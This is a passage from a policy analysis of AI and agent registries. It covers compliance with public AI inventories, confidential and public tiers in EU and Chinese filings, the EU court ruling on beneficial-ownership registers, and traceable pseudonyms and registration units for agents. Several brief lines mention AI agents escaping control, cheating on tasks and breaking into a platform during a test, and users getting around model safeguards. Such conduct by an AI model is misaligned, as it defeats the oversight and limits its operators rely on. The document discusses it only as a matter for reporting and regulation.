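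Vague definitions make this worse, because even an honest official can misjudge whether a system counts. California's definition covers any system that assists a decision with a "similarly significant effect", and six agencies changed their minds about whether they had such a system. A list of named examples would have helped. If the state had told prisons that COMPAS counted, its registry would probably have had at least one entry in the first year.

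The lack of a penalty explains less about compliance than one might expect. The Dutch register more than doubled in size without a legal duty to register, while New York's law produced little compliance despite daily fines. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Dutch ministries, unlike New York's employers, have to answer to parliament. Still, a fine that nobody is likely to impose gives an employer little reason to publish a document that could be used in a lawsuit.

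Staff shortages affect both compliance and enforcement. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer, that finding, assessing and registering AI systems takes time and capacity. In a follow-up to a 2023 audit, the Comptroller found that New York City still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use and relied on those agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). New laws require the city to open an office to examine these tools, and the city has budgeted for six positions. The office was due by June 2026, but by September the city had announced little about its work.

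Blank entries are the easiest failure to fix, because an online form can reject them. That check would not have stopped the Justice Department from pasting the same sentence into 32 entries. Catching wrong or uninformative answers takes a reader who knows the subject, as the difference between the two New York counts, one problem and 17, shows. Many of the compulsory statements by Australian departments on how they use AI are also uninformative or hard to find, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

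Missing entries take the most work to fix, because someone has to search for the unregistered systems. For public bodies, purchase records would be a sensible place to start, because an agency that forgets to report a system has usually still paid for it.

### Which findings could apply to agents

Self-classification would probably cause at least as much trouble in a registry of agents. The wholesaler could say that its software only assists the purchasing staff, just as New York's employers can say that a score is one factor among many. A law would leave less room for this if it used a factual test, such as whether the software can spend money without a person confirming each payment.

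The American inventory also suggests that the most popular agents could have the least detailed entries. In 2025 the government reduced paperwork by no longer asking for a separate entry for each use of common commercial AI tools. Agencies instead filled in a single file on which kinds of task they used such tools for. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but none had to explain what data it handled or who supervised it. If officials did the same for general-purpose agents, an agency could give one access to its email and payment systems without describing either. The inventory does let agencies mark a use as "agentic AI", which the EU's form does not.

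Some of the more encouraging results apply only to public bodies. California could write to every state agency because it had a list of them, and the Dutch Court of Audit got answers from all 70 organisations it asked. Nobody has a list of the people who run AI agents. Legislators can also question a minister every year about an incomplete register, which seems to have worked fairly well in the Netherlands, but they have no such power over a hobbyist who runs an agent.

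New York's employers are therefore a better guide to how the owners of private agents might behave. Even so, those owners may comply less often than the employers, many of which are large companies with lawyers who track new rules. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator seems unlikely to have registered under any law that relied on fines.

Access conditions could also let officials estimate what share of agents are unregistered, which New York and California could not do for the tools they covered. A website that required agents to show a registration number could count how many arrived without one, although it would miss any agent that passed itself off as a human user.

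## Public entries and confidential filings

California published its claim to have no high-risk systems, so journalists could dispute it. If the agencies' answers had gone only to a regulator, nobody outside government could have compared them with the software that state prisons were using. But publication can do harm, for example by revealing a company's trade secrets or the home address of someone who runs an agent as a hobby. Most governments publish part of what they collect and keep the rest for officials.

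| What the entry is about | What anyone can read | What only authorities can read |
|---|---|---|
| EU: most high-risk systems | The whole entry | Technical documentation, if they ask for it |
| EU: policing, migration and border systems | Nothing | A shortened entry |
| EU: critical infrastructure | Whatever the member state publishes | An entry in a national register |
| EU: tests in real-world conditions | Nothing, unless the provider agrees | A short entry about the test |
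| EU: models with systemic risk | A list of models, once the Commission publishes it | The provider's notification |
| China: algorithms | A short summary | A list of training data and a security self-assessment |
| China: public chatbots | A line in a list of filed services | A self-assessment, keyword list and test questions |
| California: frontier models | Transparency reports and large developers' safety plans | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |

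### The closed parts of the EU database

Suppose a Belgian police force buys software that helps predict whether suspects will reoffend. The provider must register the software in a secure section of the EU database, and the police must register their use of it there too. Under Article 49 of the EU AI Act, only the Commission and certain national authorities can read that section, so a suspect cannot use the database to find out whether the police have such software.

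The European Commission's *Article 74* requires those national authorities to be data protection regulators or bodies that meet the same legal conditions, so the police do not supervise their own software. *Recital 131*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits each authority to its own country's section, so a Belgian inspector could not look up whether German police use the same product.

More surprisingly, even inspectors can read little about these systems. The provider's secure entry leaves out the description of the system's data and operating logic, any certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The police force's entry leaves out the summaries of its two impact assessments. Anyone can read all of this for a recruitment tool that a city uses. If the worry is that suspects would learn to fool the software, closing the section to the public already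 addresses it. Shortening the entries as well mostly keeps information from inspectors, although it would limit the damage if someone broke into the database.

Inspectors can get the missing facts under Article 74, which gives them full access to a provider's documentation and training data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed. But a basic description of every police tool would help them decide which ones to investigate first.

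Britain publishes more. Its public register includes a police tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse, along with the tool's 46 risk factors. A similar tool in the EU would probably go into the secure section. The British entry makes it harder to defend a rule that keeps all police entries confidential, though it doesn't prove that every police tool is safe to publish.

Providers register AI for critical infrastructure with national authorities. The European Commission's examples are safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 49 does not specify what these national registers must contain or who may read them. Separate lists provide some security, since an attacker could use a single European list to choose targets. But if a product for controlling water pumps turned out to be faulty, officials would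 have to search up to 27 registers to find out where it was on sale.

Companies can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them. *Article 60* of the Act requires them to send a plan to the national authority and register the test, which may last six months and be extended for another six. Participants must normally consent. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the five-item form for these tests: an identification number, the companies involved, a description of the system, a summary of the plan, and details of any suspension or termination. Where national law allows it, a plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, so a test could begin before any official has read the plan and without the public knowing.

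A confidential entry for tests would be worth copying in a registry of agents. Companies wouldn't have to announce unreleased products, which they dislike doing, and officials could still quickly check after an accident who had been testing what. But a rule like Article 60 would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant to keep that test in a closed environment.

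### Two versions of a Chinese filing

In August 2022 China's internet regulator published its first 30 algorithm filings, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Each public filing was usually a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost no meaningful detail in them. Weibo, a social media site, described the algorithm behind its list of hot searches roughly like this:

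(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what the public entry says. A Weibo user could not learn from the entry why a topic had vanished from the trending list.

Sheehan and Du then read the user manual for companies that register their algorithms. Its screenshots showed that the regulator was collecting much more than it published. One page asked for the name and source of every data set used in training, and whether the algorithm processed biometric or other personal information. Another asked companies to upload their security self-assessment. The manual also named sections on "Algorithm Strategy" and on preventing risks but had no screenshots of them, so Sheehan and Du could not tell what companies had to enter there.

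Officials may not understand everything they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language in a meeting with the regulator. A Chinese researcher outside government might understand the self-assessments better, but cannot read them.

Sheehan and Du compare the filings with model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limitations. Model cards are meant for both experts and ordinary readers, and they often show how well the model performs for different groups of people, so readers can look for bias themselves. The Chinese public gets no such figures. The regulator decides what counts as a risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether it uses the self-assessments mainly to protect users or to control what users read.

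Even the thin public part has some value. Trivium China built its study of who makes generative AI from the published names and companies.

### Reports on frontier models

Rules for frontier models also divide information between the public and officials, as California does with its transparency reports and incident reports.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that companies also publish a "model deployment card" regularly, perhaps every quarter. Most reports on models rely on tests done before release. A deployment card would cover what happened afterwards, such as how often users got around the model's safeguards. It would also cover the company's own use of the model, including how often agents cheated on tasks or tried to escape. Companies could publish some of these figures and show the others only to auditors or regulators.

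Some figures, such as the number of escape attempts, should go to regulators first. A company that monitors thoroughly will find more attempts than one that barely looks. If both published their totals, the more careful company would appear more dangerous and would have a reason to monitor less. A regulator could ask each company how it counted.

### Arguments for and against publication

Publication lets people find out about systems that affect them. Most rejected job applicants will never search an EU database, but a journalist or a trade union can do it for them. This works only if the entries are useful, and the Weibo filing shows how easily a company can complete a public form without explaining anything.

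There is better evidence that outsiders catch mistakes. New York's State Comptroller found far more possible violations in employers' published bias audits than the city's own enforcement department had. As a public official, the Comptroller might have obtained the audits even if they hadn't been published, but the difference shows how much a second reader can find. Academics using the published US inventory found that two Justice Department offices had classified the same prison tool differently.

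Publication can also reveal omissions. California's inventory improved after journalists challenged it, although closer official checks probably helped too. But readers can only notice an omission if they already know about the missing system, so publication would not expose software that an agency had kept secret.

Companies reply that competitors would read the entries too. This objection is reasonable for a full list of training data, because a rival could learn which data sets are worth buying, but much weaker for the fields in the EU's public form. The Tallinn company, for example, would reveal that its tool compares CVs with job descriptions, which its sales brochure probably already explains.

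Security is a stronger reason for secrecy in some cases. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a biological weapon could help someone else do the same. A register could still publish that the test took place and whether the model passed, and disclose the method only to officials.

Another argument for confidentiality is that companies will be more honest if only a regulator reads their answers. New York's law on hiring software offers some support for this, since the employers that paid for a bias audit but declined to post it might have been more willing to send the results to the city in confidence. However, companies can still have reasons to mislead a regulator. In China, where the detailed filings are secret, a technology worker said developers could conceal data they should not have used.

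These arguments mostly concern companies and public bodies. The balance changes when an entry is about a private person, and the best legal guide for such entries comes from registers of company owners.

### The court ruling on company owners

A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, for example by holding at least 25% of its shares. Criminals can hide money in companies whose real owners are unknown, so in 2015 the EU required member states to set up registers of beneficial owners. At first, the public could see entries only by showing a "legitimate interest". A 2018 amendment opened the registers to everyone.

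In Luxembourg, the beneficial owner of a real estate company, whom the court called WM, and a company named Sovim each brought a challenge after the national register refused their requests to hide information from the public. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022) quotes the directive's argument that openness would let the press and civil society scrutinise ownership and would show anyone doing business with a company who was behind it. The directive also let countries hide an entry in exceptional circumstances if publishing it exposed the owner to a disproportionate risk of kidnapping, blackmail or similar harm.

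On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the rule requiring public access. Its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), summarises the reasoning. The court first found that the rule seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, because an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances, then keep the data and pass it on.

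The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify even a serious interference, and that public access could help. But eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, explains that the court found the rule neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. The older rule had already given access to anyone with a legitimate interest. The Commission argued that this interest was hard to define, but the court held that this did not justify giving everyone access. The court also found it insufficient that countries could choose to make readers register online or hide some entries.

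Campaigners objected strongly. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) calls the fear of kidnapping overstated, because the registers do not show how rich an owner is and owners can usually give a workplace address. It also reports that in 2018 Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company.

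The same paper mentions OpenLux, an investigation based on Luxembourg's register. In 2020, the year after the register opened, more companies left Luxembourg's books than joined them, for the first time in the country's history. Some owners may have left to avoid exposure, but the decline alone does not show how many of them had done anything illegal.

The ruling struck down an EU rule that required countries to open their registers to the public, but it did not ban public registers, and Latvia still publishes its ownership data. The court has remained cautious. In September 2026, it held in the Jautiva case that disclosing information on all shareholders, including minority ones, is not required (Stinga and Zachariou, 2026, *European court decides on public access to shareholder information*).

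### How restricted access has worked

Luxembourg Business Registers suspended public access to its ownership register on the day of the ruling, and at least eight countries did the same soon after. Those countries also shut out journalists and campaigners, even though the court had recognised that both had a legitimate interest. Malta's journalists regained standing access only in April 2026, according to the Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation's *Transparency win* (2026).

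A 2024 EU directive replaced open access to beneficial ownership registers with tiers of access. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes them. Police, tax authorities and similar bodies get immediate and free access, and the register must not alert the company. Banks and others with a duty to check their customers can use the register, sometimes for a fee. Anyone else must show a legitimate interest in combating money laundering, and can then see an owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence, nationality and share of the company, as well as past ownership.

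The directive presumes that journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest, as do people who may do business with the company. Since November 2026 a register has had to answer a first application within 12 working days, or 24 if it extends the deadline. Successful applicants receive a certificate that lasts three years, and registers in other countries must accept it as proof of the holder's role.

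Registers record who looks up each owner, and owners can ask to see these records. The 2018 directive suggested that countries could tell owners who had requested their data. Under the new rules, registers must not give owners information that identifies journalists or campaigners investigating money laundering. This protection is sensible because an owner who learned of an investigation early could move money or threaten the journalist.

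Restricted access has often worked badly. For *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, Transparency International tried to get ownership data in 14 countries that already had such rules by September 2025. Sweden gave access immediately, while France and Austria took around 20 days. Ireland refused on the same day because the request did not link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. Hungary refused after four months. Germany had still not answered a request from March. Finland charged €200 for general access, and Spain's electronic login did not work.

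The 2024 directive should fix some of these problems, but governments have been slow to adopt it. On 25 September 2026 the Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states that had not reported full adoption of the access rules. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria had a new system in operation by late November.

Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* argues that the campaign for public registers polarised the debate into public versus closed, and may have pushed aside questions such as which groups needed which information. When the court ruled out open access, many countries had no workable alternative ready. Designers of an agent registry could avoid this by deciding early who may see what, how quickly officials must answer access requests, and where a rejected applicant can appeal.

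### When an agent's owner is a private person

The EU's high-risk database will contain relatively little about private individuals. Article 71 limits personal data to what the Act requires, including the names and contact details of the people responsible for registering a system and legally representing its provider or deployer. A freelance developer may have to publish a contact address, but people who use AI only in their private lives do not have to register anything.

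A registry of agents could expose much more about its users. Suppose a teacher has an agent that books her medical appointments. If a public entry listed her name, the agent's purpose and its connected accounts, her pupils could find out that it had access to a fertility clinic's booking system.

Even an entry with only Maria's name could be revealing if her agent showed the same permanent registration number everywhere. A forum that recorded the number could look up her name. Several websites could combine their records to reconstruct her day, or a data broker could buy the records and do the same. A public car register would create a similar problem, but only for places where someone records number plates. An agent may visit hundreds of websites in an hour, and each one can store the number automatically.

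A law requiring publication of every agent owner's name would probably be hard to defend under the 2022 ruling. Publication would serve legitimate aims, such as helping victims find whoever is responsible, but a government would have to explain why it was strictly necessary if a confidential register could serve the same aims. The interference with privacy could also be worse than for company owners, whose entries mainly concern their business activities. Transparency International EU's point about workplace addresses would not apply to Maria, who runs her agent from home.

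Companies have a much weaker claim to this protection. A public entry for the wholesaler's purchasing agent, with the company's name, address and a summary of what the agent may do, would expose little about anyone's private life. A registry could therefore publish the names of companies and keep private owners' names confidential. It would need a rule for people who do business under their own names, since a plumber's registered address may also be the family home.

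### Layered access for agents

In principle, the layers of access used for company ownership records could be adapted to agents fairly easily. Maria would submit one entry, and the law would specify which fields each kind of reader could see. Police investigating a fraud might see everything. A bank might see her name and the agent's spending limit before it opened an account, and the victim of a harmful action might get only a name and an address for court papers.

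Speed is the biggest difficulty. The ownership rules presume that people who may do business with a company have a legitimate interest, and the obvious equivalent for agents is a shop that an agent wants to buy from. But a shop cannot wait 12 working days to approve a grocery order. Software would have to answer routine requests immediately, while officials handled unusual ones, such as a journalist's.

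People would have to trust the registry's staff to apply the rules fairly, since officials can easily interpret "legitimate interest" too narrowly, as happened in Ireland and Hungary. They would also have to trust every authorised reader not to leak the information. That becomes harder as the number of readers grows, and an agent registry's readers could include millions of shops.

### A public status with private details

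A simpler registry would show the public only whether an agent's registration was valid, suspended or expired. The authority would keep the rest of the entry to itself, much as McKernon and colleagues propose for models. A shop could then look up an agent by its number and refuse it if its registration was suspended, without learning anything about Maria.

Under this design, outsiders could tell that an agent was missing from the registry, but not that its owner had left half the form blank or given a false address. Researchers found the blanks in the American inventory only because the government had published the entries. With a status-only registry, shops would have to trust the authority to check the entries itself. Regular inspections by an independent auditor, with published results, would make that trust more reasonable.

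A status check also doesn't stop websites from combining their records if Maria's agent shows them all the same number. They could build a profile of the agent's activity without knowing her name, then identify her as soon as the agent entered her name to make a booking.

### Pseudonyms that a registry can trace

Hadfield and colleagues try to solve this with "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers". In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that a person has a different code for each website. For Maria's agent, the arrangement could work in four steps:

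1. Maria proves her identity to a registry and registers the agent.
2. The agent shows one code to a forum and a different code to a grocery shop, so the two websites cannot match their records by comparing codes.
3. Each website chooses how much to check. The forum might ignore the code or only confirm that it is valid, while a bank might ask what the agent has permission to spend.
4. If the agent posts false accusations about a neighbour, the neighbour can take the forum's code to court. A judge can then order the release of Maria's name.

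To make leaks less likely, a neutral third party could hold sensitive information such as Maria's name in escrow and release all or part of it only through a proper legal process. Hadfield and colleagues believe this system could begin with voluntary industry standards, without a new law or public body. A voluntary system would start sooner, but people like MJ Rathbun's operator could ignore it until websites such as GitHub required a code.

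The codes protect Maria best when her agent is reading or posting under a pseudonym. They protect her much less when it orders groceries, because the shop needs her name and address for delivery. The codes would also make it harder for websites to warn one another about a bad agent. If the forum banned Maria's agent for spam, the agent could show a different code at the next forum. Only the registry could link the two codes, so it would need a way to receive complaints and suspend all of an agent's codes at once.

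This design moves most of the trust from websites to the registry and whoever holds the names. Either could cause serious harm by selling or losing the records that link codes to people. Websites would still have to keep accurate logs, because a mistake could lead a court to identify the wrong owner. People would also have to trust the courts to reject weak requests. Requiring requests to be lawful gives little protection in a country where criticising the government is a crime, since the police there could lawfully demand the name of anyone whose agent had posted a complaint.

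## What gets registered when an agent is assembled from changing parts

A registry that issues codes for Maria's agent has to decide what the codes identify. Her agent may run on one company's model today and another's next month, with tools she switches on and off and a memory that grows as she uses it. It is unclear which of these changes, if any, would make it a different agent that needs a new entry.

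Existing registers mostly assume that an entry describes a named product with one provider and a stated purpose. Software that scores CVs fits this description well enough. An agent, however, combines a model, written instructions, tools, memory, permissions and sometimes other agents. Several companies and people choose these parts, and the software chooses some itself while running.

### One product with 3,072 configurations

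Suppose the Tallinn company replaces its scoring tool with a recruiting agent that reads applications, ranks the applicants, writes to them and books interviews. The company wrote the agent's main instructions, but each customer picks one of three models trained by other companies and switches on any of ten tools, such as web search, a calendar or the customer's email account.

Each tool can be on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ or 1,024 combinations of tools. With three models to choose from, the total is:

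3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 configurations

If the company tested one configuration a day, it would need more than eight years to test them all. An eleventh tool would double the number of configurations.

One form with 13 tick boxes, three for the models and ten for the tools, could describe any of the 3,072 configurations, so the agent does not need a separate entry for each. Most of the differences also matter very little. Suppose only three of the tools let the agent do something hard to undo, such as sending a rejection. A register that recorded the model and those three tools would have to distinguish only 3 × 2³ = 24 configurations.

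Instructions and memory are harder to record because no tick box can capture them. The city of Antwerp might add an instruction to prefer applicants who live nearby, which could disadvantage some groups more than any of the tools would. After six months, the agent may have stored notes on which applicants the city hired, and these notes may affect its rankings.

Now suppose Antwerp lets the agent arrange interviews by calling a scheduling agent that another company runs. If the scheduling agent had 64 configurations, the pair would have 3,072 × 64 = 196,608. The Tallinn company could not calculate the true number, because it does not know how the other company built its agent.

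### Filling in the forms

The table below fills in the EU form for high-risk systems, in the version that the European Commission publishes, for the Tallinn company's agent.

| Field | Entry for the recruiting agent | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Provider and anyone acting for it | The Tallinn company | Yes |
| 4. Trade name and other reference | One product name | Partly: it does not identify the configuration |
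| 5. Purpose and functions | Ranks applicants, writes to them and books interviews | Partly: the functions depend on the customer's tools |
| 6. Data and operating logic | Varies with the model, tools and added instructions | Fails |
| 7. Status | On the market | Partly: it cannot show that one of the three models is no longer available |
| 8–9. Outside certificate | Blank | Not needed |
| 10. Member states | Estonia and Belgium | Yes |
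| 11. Declaration of conformity | One signed statement | Partly: it covers configurations that nobody has tested |
| 12. Instructions for use | A manual for three models and ten tools | Partly: it cannot explain the outside scheduling agent |
| 13. Link | The product's web page | Yes |

Most of the form still works fairly well for such an agent. The company could answer point 6 by listing all the data that any configuration might use. That answer would be accurate, but an applicant could not learn from it what Antwerp's agent reads. This information belongs in Antwerp's own entry, but the city could fit it only into the summaries of its impact assessments.

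Suppose a partner in Suzhou, China, offers the same agent to job seekers through a public app. The app calls models that other companies have filed, so the partner can use local registration. The names of the company and the app are easy to register, and so is the model if there is only one. If the app uses three, it would have to show the name and filing number of whichever one it was using.

The Chinese registration does not cover the tools and permissions, just as it did not for the booking assistant in Chengdu. Nor does it cover the scheduling agent, which may run on a different model that the app does not name.

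### What EU law makes of agents

The AI Act does not define the word "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that people use the term for different kinds of software, and that agents come under the Act's rules for both general-purpose models and AI systems. It describes these views as preliminary.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately. The model's developer has duties for the model, and the Tallinn company has duties for the recruiting agent. The Future Society, a non-profit, took the same view in a 2025 report and argued that model developers bear particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources. Staes-Polet describes an agent in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*,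 a talk about that report, as a general-purpose model with added "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to its tools.

That is a good reason to make model developers do much of the safety work, but not to rely on them to register agents. The developer of the model Antwerp chose has probably never heard of the Tallinn company's customers and cannot know which tools those customers have switched on.

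The recruiting agent itself is easy to classify. Of the nine common categories of agent that Nannini and colleagues list, they put agents that screen CVs and rank candidates firmly in the high-risk class. They find that most agents have much the same internal design, but their legal treatment depends on the field they work in, what they do to the outside world and whose rights they affect. A customer-service agent, for example, becomes high-risk if a firm connects it to decisions about credit. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory would make a much better registry entry than the description of "operating logic" that the EU requires.

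A general-purpose agent is harder to classify. Suppose a supermarket has an AI office assistant that reads email and edits spreadsheets, and a manager tells it to shortlist applicants for cashier jobs. The assistant is now doing high-risk work, although the supermarket has not bought or installed anything new.

The European Commission addressed this kind of case in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under them, a provider could not use a disclaimer to avoid the high-risk class if its marketing or examples promoted high-risk uses. The limits on use would have to be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed,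 multi-purpose systems are high-risk.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about who would then be the provider. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, considers an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, and concludes that the provider's duties fall on the agent's maker. That conclusion is too quick, given what two law firms have said. DLA Piper understands the draft to put the burden on whoever decides on and directs the high-risk use, and Paul Weiss warns that a business can become the provider by configuring a general-purpose model for a listed use.

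The 2026 amendments to Article 25 of the Act partly settle the matter. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its new provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

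The company named in the register may therefore depend on how the maker described the assistant. If the maker advertised it to personnel departments, the maker should probably register it. If the maker consistently excluded recruitment, the supermarket would probably become the provider when its manager typed that instruction, though few managers would realise this. The supermarket would then have to register a system it did not build, without any right under Article 25 to the maker's documentation.

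Under the draft guidelines, regulators would assess several AI systems together if their joint outputs materially influenced a decision about a person, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A scheduling agent that only finds a free hour would probably not have that influence, but one that dropped applicants who took more than a day to reply would affect who got the job, so the two agents should count as one high-risk system. Paul Weiss adds that a company could not exempt the combination by pointing to one harmless part of it.

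Assessing the agents' risk as a whole is sensible, but someone still has to register the combined system. If Antwerp's agent found the scheduling agent by itself, no person decided to combine them. Antwerp seems the best candidate to register the system, because it gave its agent permission to call others and could withdraw that permission.

Gardhouse and colleagues trace such problems to the Act's assumptions that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a defined role. The makers of an agent's tools often have no defined role under the Act. For example, a company that supplies a web search tool is normally neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act mostly leaves its cooperation to contracts.

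Interactions between agents are another gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that agents can cause harm together even when no single output is harmful. But according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, it gives model providers no guidance on how to prevent this or whether doing so is their job. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, would move oversight towards the "orchestration layer", the software that divides work between agents and tools. A registry based on this idea would focus on whoever controls that software. In the example, this would be Antwerp, or both Antwerp and the Tallinn company if the agent runs on the company's computers.

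### What agent developers disclose

Some researchers have already tried to describe agents in a standard form. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of agents in use, with 67 entries. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers only 30 agents but in more depth.

Staufer and colleagues chose the 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with little supervision, plan at least three tool uses by itself, change things in its environment and handle loosely described tasks. It also had to be popular or come from an important company, and be available to the public for general use. The sample contains 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

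The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, using only what was public at the end of 2025 and any corrections from developers. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Most of the gaps were about safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% in the rest of the index.

| Information that developers made public | Agents (of 30) | Share |
|---|---|---|
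| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | 67% |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 | 60% |
| An AI safety framework that applies to it | 15 | 50% |
| How it treats websites' rules on automated access | 14 | 47% |
| Whether it tells people by default that it is an AI | 9 | 30% |
| Stable technical details by which websites can recognise it | 7 | 23% |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 | 17% |
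| A safety report on the agent, not only on its model | 4 | 13% |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 | 10% |
| A cryptographic signature on its web requests | 1 | 3% |

For a registry, the figures on recognising agents are probably the most worrying, because a website cannot look up an agent it cannot identify. Six of the 30 agents make their traffic resemble that of a person using Chrome. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that a website could confirm where they came from.

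The index also shows that the recruiting agent is a realistic example. Nine of the 13 business platforms let customers choose the model, and 12 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. This can make it unclear who is responsible for an agent. HubSpot, for example, cannot foresee everything its customers will do with their agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

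For such a product, Staufer and colleagues described the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. An official doing the same for the Tallinn company's product would assume that all ten tools were on and would need to examine only three configurations, one for each model. This is a good shortcut, but it needs an adjustment for tools that act as safeguards. If one optional tool asks a recruiter to approve every rejection, the agent is more dangerous with that tool off.

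An index of prominent products cannot replace a register. The Tallinn company's agent would not qualify because it does only recruitment, and agents that companies use internally are also excluded. Participation is voluntary too. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied, and four offered substantive comments.

### Five possible units of registration

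Each entry in a registry could cover a provider, a model, a product, a deployment or an instance. A deployment is one customer's use of the product with its own settings, and an instance is a single running copy.

Suppose the Tallinn company sells its agent to 200 employers, each of which receives 30 applications a day. If the software starts a new instance for every application, it creates 6,000 instances a day, or about 2.2 million a year. While checking an applicant's diploma, one instance sends a college's website so many requests that the site crashes. The college wants to know whom to contact. The last column of the table assumes that the agent showed a number leading to its registry entry.

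| Unit | Entries in the example | How long an entry is likely to hold | What the college would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1 | Years | The Tallinn company's name, but not which customer was using the agent |
| Model | 3 | Months | The model's developer, which may supply thousands of other products |
| Product | 1 | Until the functions change | What the software is for and who made it, but not who was using it |
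| Deployment | 200 | Until the customer changes its settings | That Antwerp was using the agent, and with which tools |
| Running instance | About 2.2 million a year | Seconds or minutes | Which copy sent the requests, but not whose it was unless the entry named the deployment |

Registering providers takes little work, and the list changes slowly. The proposed AI AGENT Act in the US takes this approach. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents used the special interfaces that large platforms would have to offer. The commission could deregister a provider that broke the rules, but if one customer misused an otherwise good product, this could penalize the other customers too. For example, removing the Tallinn company could cut off all 200 employers because of a mistake by the one in Antwerp.

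Model entries help people find every product that shares a fault, but they would hardly help the college. Product entries are better for buyers. Officials can also use them to check the provider's general claims, but the entries would not include Antwerp's added instructions.

The deployment seems the best unit for tracing an act, because it identifies the organisation that gave the agent its permissions and can withdraw them. That organisation may not be legally at fault, since a programming error in Tallinn could have caused the crash, but the college would at least know whom to ask first.

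The main objection is that 200 employers, many of them small, would have to do the paperwork. The Tallinn company could do most of it automatically, because its software already records which model and tools each customer has selected. An employer would only have to confirm the entry and add anything the software could not record. This would be harder for people like MJ Rathbun's operator, who combined several companies' services.

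Instances are too numerous and short-lived to register individually. They also raise questions that a registry clerk should not have to answer. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether these are one agent or many. They compare an agent whose parts change gradually to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its owners have replaced every plank.

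Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each act to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents by their goals. They believe the law will eventually need both, because people cannot fully control agents and may have to deter them directly. The college needs only thin identity, because it can complain to Antwerp without knowing whether two copies of the recruiting agent have the same goals.

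The proposal offers a practical way to handle instances. People would own a new kind of company that AI agents run, and a managing agent would hold the company's master key. That agent could give each copy a digital token with limited permissions. One copy might be allowed to inspect settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check the token without having to decide whether the two copies were the same agent.

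The same method could work without a new kind of company. Antwerp could register its deployment once, and the software could give each copy a temporary token linked to that entry. One copy's token might let it read the recruiters' calendar but not send a rejection. Antwerp would have to log which copy used which token so that it could explain what led to the college's complaint.

Hadfield and colleagues say such identifiers should work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and should record where an agent came from when somebody copies it, splits it into different versions or merges it with another. Temporary tokens can identify the short-lived copies. But if Antwerp copied its agent, gave the copy new instructions and lent it to the city's housing department, the copy would need its own entry, with a reference to the original.

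### Linking the entries

A registry can cover more than one unit. Each deployment's entry could point to a product, and each product's entry to the models it can use. In the example, this takes 204 entries: one for the product, three for the models and 200 for the deployments. The EU already links public deployers to products, and China already links applications to models.

The college could then trace the agent's token to Antwerp's deployment, then to the Tallinn company's product, and then to the model Antwerp had selected. Officials could also start with a faulty model and find the products that offered it, then the employers that had switched it on.

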